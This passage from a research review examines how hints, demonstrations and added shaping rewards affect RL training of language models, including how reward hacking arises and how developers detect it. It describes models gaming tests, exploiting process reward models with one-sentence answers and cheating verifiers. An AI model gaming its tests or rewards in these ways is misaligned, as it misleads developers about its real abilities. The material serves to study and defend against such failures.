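Liao and colleagues blame overfitting for the supervised results and a mismatch between the model and DeepSeek-R1 for LUFFY's. Early in training, responses grew much longer as the models imitated DeepSeek-R1. Llama's word choice became highly random and its response length fluctuated, while Qwen3-4B earned very low rewards at first. Xia and colleagues also suspect a mismatch in Llama's case, but they copied these scores from Liao and colleagues rather than repeating the test.

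A mismatch can do harm even if every demonstration is correct. In supervised training, the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If each token carries a 0.1% risk of straying into text unlike anything in the demonstrations, only 37% of solutions will not have strayed after 1,000 tokens. In the rest, the model has to recover from situations it never practised in.

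Differences between the starting models partly explain why LUFFY did so well in its developers' tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 19.0% and had a lot to gain from any clear example of a finished solution. Qwen3-4B started at 65.8% after extensive reinforcement learning of its own, so imitation could disrupt habits that already worked.

But the two groups also report different results for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yan and colleagues found a lead of 5.5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, while Liao and colleagues found a lead of 0.6. Both took their demonstrations from the same collection and trained for 500 steps of 128 problems, but Yan and colleagues had 45,000 problems and Liao and colleagues had 15,000. Liao and colleagues' model therefore saw each demonstration about 4.3 times instead of 1.4, which may have encouraged memorisation. They also used LUFFY's published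 code and matched only the batch size and number of steps, so the other settings may have suited their models poorly.

The choice of demonstrator probably matters as well. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, gave the same Qwen3-4B supervised training on 2,500 solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. The trained model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 60.0% on AIME 2025. Liao and colleagues' student fell from 52.1% and 43.1% to 14.4% and 22.1% after learning from DeepSeek-R1. The groups used different training data and tests, so the difference can't all be attributed to the demonstrator. But supervised training clearly doesn't have to lower this model's scores.

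### Partial solutions as starting points

Giving the model only the opening of a solution should reduce the mismatch, because the model writes the rest itself. Qu and colleagues put the opening in the prompt. Other methods treat the opening as part of the rollout and train on it, so the model also learns to write the teacher's text.

In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) show two ways this can fail. In the first, they shortened the openings on a fixed schedule. Entropy, a measure of how random the model's choice of tokens is, dropped rapidly, then rose sharply late in training, and the run collapsed. They conclude that the model had memorised surface patterns without absorbing the underlying knowledge.

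The second failure comes from comparing guided and unguided rollouts in one group. Suppose three of four guided rollouts are correct and all four unguided ones are wrong. With GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. Every positive advantage then goes to a solution that begins with the teacher's text. Teacher openings are also often longer than the model's own writing, which increases their influence.

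In one run, the average reward of the guided rollouts kept rising while that of the unguided ones collapsed. Zhang and colleagues report that the model eventually lost the ability to reason without hints and got better only at completing text. This dependence on hints developed even though the outcome reward was unchanged.

The failure looks less severe in Zhang and colleagues' ablation. The same change to their method, pooling the two kinds of rollout, gave a test accuracy of 57.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, compared with 58.6% for the full method and 56.5% for ordinary GRPO. A model that had lost its unguided ability could not have beaten GRPO on tests without hints. The score may come from an earlier checkpoint, because for runs that crashed they report the last checkpoint before the crash.

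ADHint sets the length of the opening by how often the model fails unaided, up to 20% of the solution for models that read images. It then rescales the advantages. Suppose one of four unguided rollouts is correct and three of four guided ones are, so that the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1:

| Rollout | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | +2 | −0.5 |
| Guided | +0.67 | −1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues count an unaided success three times as much as a guided one. They also stop the update from penalizing the opening of a guided rollout that fails, because the opening was presumably correct and penalizing it had caused spikes in entropy.

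They tested LUFFY on four models of this kind, and it scored 7.3 to 33.8 points below GRPO. They suggest the length of their demonstrations was the cause. These averaged 3,100 tokens, but Yan and colleagues had used solutions of up to 8,192. Zhang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues were both promoting rival methods, and may have put less work into tuning LUFFY than its developers did. Even so, LUFFY worked for its developers but scored below GRPO on six of seven models elsewhere, so it is risky to adopt without testing.

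### Habits that pass a correctness check

Mahdavi and colleagues designed SPLICE to let a student model learn from problems that the demonstrator fails. The demonstrator, a larger Qwen3 model, writes a solution while a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares its progress with a reference solution. If the finished solution is wrong, the tutor cuts the text back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the demonstrator's own style. The demonstrator continues from there, and the hints become more revealing if it stays stuck. The student's training data excludes the failed passages.

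The tutor accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, 768 of them written without help. The same student learned from five versions of the data:

| Training data | Solutions | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more (of 1,440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unedited, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, all accepted | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
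| The same, without damaged solutions | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| The same, without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Repairing the demonstrator's failures worked better than copying or discarding them. But the last three rows matter more for inherited faults, because they include only solutions that the tutor judged several times and approved each time.

Some accepted solutions still had defects. In 98 cases, an automatic step had garbled the reasoning while shortening it, and in 18, some of the reasoning had ended up in the final proof. The check covered only the final proof, although the student also learned from the reasoning before it. Removing 121 solutions, including these and a few that answered the wrong problem, raised the number of high-scoring proofs from 25 to 41. Those proofs covered only five and six problems respectively, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

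Another 219 solutions contained the most revealing hints but showed no sign of progress. After Mahdavi and colleagues removed these too, the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts without being cut off, up from 820. Among the rest, the share stuck in repetition fell from 80% to 70%. The student had apparently learned to keep writing without making progress, even though the demonstrations it learned from ended in correct proofs.

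The student also learned to imitate the tutor. The tutor's hints typically consisted of a statement that the reasoning was unfinished, followed by questions. No tutor was present in the tests, but students trained on the second-last version wrote similar passages in 30.5% of their proof attempts, while students trained on unedited solutions never did. Hints made up less than 5% of the training text but a fifth to a quarter of the initial training loss, because the student assigned them low probability. Supervised training concentrates on whatever text is unfamiliar to the model, including traces of how the developer made the data.

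This habit may be harmless or even useful. The student explored more options after such passages, and attempts that contained them scored 0.16 points higher than attempts at the same problem without them. Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that the passages caused the higher scores.

### Inheriting an exploit

A demonstrator can pass on reward hacking in the same way, and a verifier is a poor filter against it. Suppose a teacher solves half of its programming problems honestly and games the tests in another 1%. If the developer keeps only solutions that pass, gamed ones make up 1/51 of the demonstrations, or about 2%. The filter roughly doubles their share because it removes honest failures but keeps gamed solutions that pass.

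A student that copies this mixture perfectly will game the tests 2% of the time. If Qwen3-4B had started the LeetCode experiment at that rate instead of 0.09%, the chance of at least one hack among the 256 rollouts in a training step would have been 99.4% instead of 21%. Supervised training can teach a model an exploit that it would otherwise have had to discover during reinforcement learning, so premise 3 fails again.

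Removing the gamed solutions from the demonstrations may not stop a model from learning to game tests. In the experiment with the deleted instruction, GPT-4o gamed tests more often after learning from GPT-4o-mini's honest programs, though the GPT-4.1 models did not.

Subliminal learning makes it harder to choose a teacher. A closely related teacher should reduce the mismatch that may have hurt LUFFY, but it may also be the most likely to pass on faults that no filter can detect.

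### Using demonstrations against an exploit

Demonstrations can also raise the honest share of rewarded solutions. In the earlier example, 0.1% of all rollouts were honest successes and 1% were exploits, so only 9% of the rewarded rollouts were honest. LUFFY adds one honest solution to the model's own seven rollouts in every group. Those seven contain an average of 0.007 honest successes and 0.07 exploits, so the honest share of rewarded solutions rises to 1.007/1.077, or 93.5%.

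Bottman and Oblomkov found that a preliminary round of training kept a model mostly honest, which gives this some support. That round used rewards, but demonstrations could serve the same purpose if they help the model succeed honestly more often. Azarbal and colleagues came closer to using demonstrations. They reduced deception by having a model write responses under an instruction to be honest, then training it on those responses with the instruction removed.

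The protection is limited. If one of the model's seven rollouts is an exploit and the other six fail, the exploit and the demonstration both get an advantage of +0.75, so the update reinforces both. LUFFY gives each demonstrated token a weight of at most 0.25, while the model's own tokens start with a weight of 1. The demonstration does appear in every group, and it is probably longer, but the model can already produce the exploit.

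If the exploit spreads anyway and all seven rollouts fool the verifier, all eight rewards are 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model no longer learns anything from the honest demonstration in the group. Supervised training on honest solutions would keep pulling the model back, because it ignores the reward. Supervised training copies a teacher's faults for the same reason, but in this case it would be the stronger safeguard.

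## Direct comparisons and how each failure can be detected

Most of the evidence comes from separate experiments, each with its own model, problems and budget. Answering the title question directly would require training the same model with hints or demonstrations in some runs and an added reward term in others, then counting the hacks in all of them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest substitute compares added rewards with easier problems, which, like hints and demonstrations, leave the reward function unchanged.

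### A star with ten branches

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through star-shaped graphs. The prompt lists which numbered points are connected, and the model must give the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. The hard version has ten branches of length ten, and the model never solved it before training. The verifier compares the answer with the true path, so the model has little to exploit.

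Ordinary training with a version of GRPO got nowhere, as expected. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods meant for scarce rewards.

VinePPO credits each step with the change it makes to the model's chance of success. It estimates that chance by letting the model finish the solution three times from the points before and after the step. All of these attempts failed too, so every estimate and every difference was zero.

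Progress rewards use a stronger model, the prover, to make the extra attempts. The update weights each step by

Â + 5 · [V(after the step) − V(before the step)]

where Â is the rollout's ordinary advantage and V the prover's estimated success rate. One prover solved about 65% of the hard graphs and another about 85%. They gave non-zero step signals about 50% and 60% of the time, so the model now had plenty to learn from. It still solved none of the hard graphs, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

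This method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, although the bracketed term resembles it. Each step is weighted only by its own difference, so a step that improves the prover's chances keeps its credit even if the next step undoes the improvement.

Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model they were guiding. Noise may also have contributed. Suppose a step has no effect on a prover's 65% success rate. Two estimates of that rate, each from three attempts, will still differ 67% of the time. At a success rate of 85%, the figure is 51%. A non-zero signal on half of the steps is therefore weak evidence that the signal is informative.

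The third method, best-of-N training, rewards the model for getting at least one correct answer in N attempts (here eight), which is meant to encourage more varied responses. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula gives wrong answers a weight of about 7, which Prakash and Buvanesh capped at 3. Eight wrong answers therefore still update the model, but only by pushing it away from what it just wrote. On graphs with five branches of length five, which ordinary training could solve, this method caused the model to repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model stabilized training, but the model still learned nothing.

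All of these methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of progress rewards and best-of-N training, so their implementation may explain some of the failure on the hard graphs. They tried several settings, though, and ran the two slower methods about five times as long.

### Easier problems and narrow strategies

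Easier graphs solved the problem without any change to the reward or the algorithm, but only if they were the right ones. Each mixture below contained equal shares of every kind of graph:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | What the model did | Did it learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Solved both kinds | Yes |
| Two branches of length five | Often explored two branches, then answered | No |
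| Five branches of length two | Looked up the answer in the list of connections | No |
| All three | Solved all four kinds | Yes |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easier half. Exploring two branches works well when there are only two, but with ten it would find the right branch at most a fifth of the time.

The model earned its reward legitimately in these runs, so this isn't reward hacking in the strict sense. But the choice of problems introduced a bias, much as a hint or a demonstration can. The last row suggests that adding suitable problems to the mixture is a remedy, since the narrow problems then did no lasting harm.

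Qu and colleagues found that easy mathematics problems held back progress on hard ones, and examined this further by training on just one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard problem, while an equally easy but closely related one slowed it much less. Putting a partial solution in the prompt worked better than adding either easy problem.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar difference in *RL Grokking Recipe* with programming puzzles about sorting coloured tapes. To solve the target puzzles, a model had to write a program that recognises a given colour sequence. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. This probably explains why easier problems helped with the star graphs, which all require the same kind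 of search, but not with a mixed set of mathematics problems.

### A temporary reward that ended the stall

The same puzzles provide a strong case for added rewards. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the target puzzles even with 128 attempts each, and training with an all-or-nothing reward didn't help. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps, then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Partial credit can easily stall in this way. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct.

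But this stage was useful as a warm-up. When Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Training with the partial reward had got the model to occasionally write a complete solution, much as a hint might have done. Because the final stage gave no partial credit, the model could no longer gain anything from incomplete programs. The method did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a complete solution.

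The results may differ from those on the star graphs because the rewards measured different things. Passing more tests is part of solving the puzzle, and a program can check it, whereas a progress reward depends on whether another model could finish the solution.

Partial credit matters less when the model already succeeds sometimes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the same two kinds of reward and found that they led to the same result on 97% of training tasks. Partial credit sped up early learning and slightly improved the success rate for single attempts, but models trained with it did worse when they had many attempts per problem.

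*FLARE* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for coding agents. It found higher pass rates on all four benchmarks when it added a reward model's scores to the outcome reward and kept the data and number of rollouts the same. Pass rates don't show how the agents passed, so this is evidence about usefulness more than about hacking.

### Hints compared with distillation

Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, compared eleven training methods on 20,830 visual mathematics problems that were very hard for the model, Qwen2-VL-2B. At the start, 85% to 97% of GRPO's groups contained only wrong answers. None of the methods added a shaping term, but the comparison does put several kinds of help side by side. On 477 problems from a different source, the results included:

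| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| GRPO | 27.5% |
| Distillation from a larger model, without an outcome reward | 29.1% |
| GRPO with distillation that fades out | 30.6% |
| GRPO with hints that fade out | 31.2% |
| GRPO with both | 30.8% |

Each hint was the opening part of a reference solution. The share of attempts that received one fell from 95% to 5% over the first 300 training steps, then to zero for the last 200. The gain therefore lasted after the hints were removed. Also training the model to reproduce the hint text made no clear difference. Fu ran each method only once, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. Fu also tested and rejected guessing and format rewards as explanations for the main gains.

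In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured hacking rates for a different kind of help. They found that easier training problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

The missing experiment would also have to compare runs that use the same information, because otherwise a difference in hacking might only reflect which run had the better information. *H²R* (2026), for example, breaks mathematics problems into sub-questions and rewards the model for answering them. A developer could reward the model for answering these sub-questions in one run and put them in the prompt as hints in another. Any difference in hacking would then come from how the developer used the information.

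### When the added reward rises alone

Without such an experiment, a developer can still watch for each failure during training. A hacked shaping term is the easiest to spot, because the reward from that term rises while correctness stalls.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. With one process reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With another, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

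The developer has to record each reward separately to see this pattern when several are combined. For example, if a model's success rate stays at 0.3 while a format bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the total rises from 0.4 to 1.1, which looks like progress.

Tiwari and colleagues also devised a test for rewards earned through style. They had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

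| Solutions | Average step score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| After training, as written | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in process reward model score during training, or 43%. The other 57% reflects content that the model still scored highly after the wording changed, which isn't necessarily better mathematics, since accuracy hardly improved.

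Response length can be another clue, but it may rise or fall. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that one process reward model led to empty or nonsensical responses, while another led to a single long step containing the whole solution. Both exploits had also appeared during the development of PURE. An alarm for short responses would miss the single long step.

The usual fixes are to cap the added reward or to give it only for correct answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* does both, even though it claims that its shaping already preserves the best policy. Sun and colleagues' warm-up suggests a third fix, dropping the added reward once the model begins to succeed.

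### Testing with and without help

To detect dependence on hints, a developer has to measure success with and without them throughout training. A gap at one point isn't enough, because it may show only that the hint is useful. For example, half a reference solution raised the success rate of Fu's model from 7.2% to 34.4% before any training. The warning sign is hinted success that keeps rising while unhinted success stays flat.

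By changing one instruction, Qu and colleagues improved a model's performance with hints but reduced its performance without them. They normally told the model to study a partial solution and complete it. In the altered version, the model had to continue without repeating or mentioning anything from the partial solution. Under the normal instruction, the model often revisited the earlier steps, which probably helped it learn to reach them on its own. A model's dependence on hints can therefore come from the instructions given with them as well as from how much they reveal.

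Developers usually respond by making hints weaker or rarer. HiLL favours hints that the model relies on less, while *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) lowers the hint level as the model becomes more likely to succeed alone. In its analysis, hints tend to weaken once the unhinted success rate exceeds

1 − 2^(−1/K)

where K is the number of unhinted attempts. For K = 8, the threshold is 8.3%, the point at which a group of eight is as likely as not to contain a correct answer. Unlike PieceHint's fixed schedule, this one follows the model's progress.

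Testing under both prompts also helps detect reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* added a sentence to the training prompt suggesting that the test would pass. Models exploited its loophole nearly 100% of the time with that sentence and hardly ever without it. A developer who tested only without the sentence would not know that a similar one from a user might bring the hacking back.

### Copied habits and cheated verifiers

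Copied habits may leave accuracy unchanged, so developers need to check the text itself, for instance for passages like those that SPLICE's students picked up from the absent tutor. Entropy can also be a warning sign. Qu and colleagues found that long supervised training on human solutions made a model memorise them and left its entropy low. When training stopped early, its entropy was high and it didn't write reliably in either its own style or the humans'. Developers can clean the demonstrations or, as Qu and colleagues prefer, use them only as hints so that the model never trains on their text.

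Cheating the verifier leaves no such trace in the scores, because the training reward rises just as it would if the model were improving. This happened in the benchmark with the planted loophole. Only a stronger, independent check reveals the cheating.

A verifier can also reject correct answers. Fu's training reward accepted answers only in a required format and scored the untrained model at 3.5%, while a check of what the answers meant scored the same responses at 43.4%. The model could have gained about 40 points by changing its format, without learning any mathematics. An outcome reward like this also rewards format, which the developer may not have intended.

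The table gives one numerical illustration of each failure. The figures for dependence are invented, and the rest come from the experiments above.

| Failure | Warning sign | Illustration | Usual repair | Does an accuracy test without hints catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked shaping term | Added reward rises, correctness stalls | Step score from 0.1 to over 0.8, accuracy at most 4% | Cap it, require a correct answer, or drop it after a warm-up | Usually |
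| Dependence on hints | Only hinted success rises | 34% to 80% with hints, 7% to 8% without | Fade the hints or make them less revealing | Yes, but not the cause |
| Narrow strategy from easier problems | Only the easier problems improve | Reward stuck at 0.5 in an equal mixture | Add a wider range of problems | Only if the test has hard problems |
| Copied habits | Changes in style, length or entropy | Tutor-like passages in 30.5% of proof attempts, up from none | Clean the demonstrations or use them only as hints | Only if they cause wrong answers |
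| Cheated verifier | A stronger check disagrees | Hacks in 79% of attempts | Close the loophole or penalise hacks | Only if the test uses a different check |

### When the accuracy test misleads

The choice of test matters even for failures that an accuracy test should catch. Fu had used one set of 319 problems through four rounds of research to check whether methods worked beyond the hardest training problems. Across all eleven methods, the ranking on this set was roughly the reverse of the ranking on the problems from a different source, with a rank correlation of −0.74. For a set of 800 very hard problems held out from training, the correlation was +0.89.

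Fu traces the reversal to multiple-choice questions, which made up 69% of the misleading set. These questions had four options, and every method scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A method could therefore do well on the set by preserving the model's habit of giving short answers. GRPO with hints scored 21.3% on the set and plain GRPO scored 27.6%, so a developer with no other test would have concluded that hints did harm. Fu withdrew three earlier conclusions as a result.

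The scoring program can also distort comparisons. Fu found that automatic answer extraction lowered some methods' scores by up to 30 points and others by much less, enough to reverse their ranking. Fu therefore had a language model read each full response without being told which method produced it.

A reader like this can fix errors in extracting the answer, but if it judges only whether the answer is right, it will pass a solution that guesses six primes or copies a number from a hint. To catch such shortcuts, it has to examine the reasoning, and even then it may miss many of them, as Ren and colleagues' panel of language models did.
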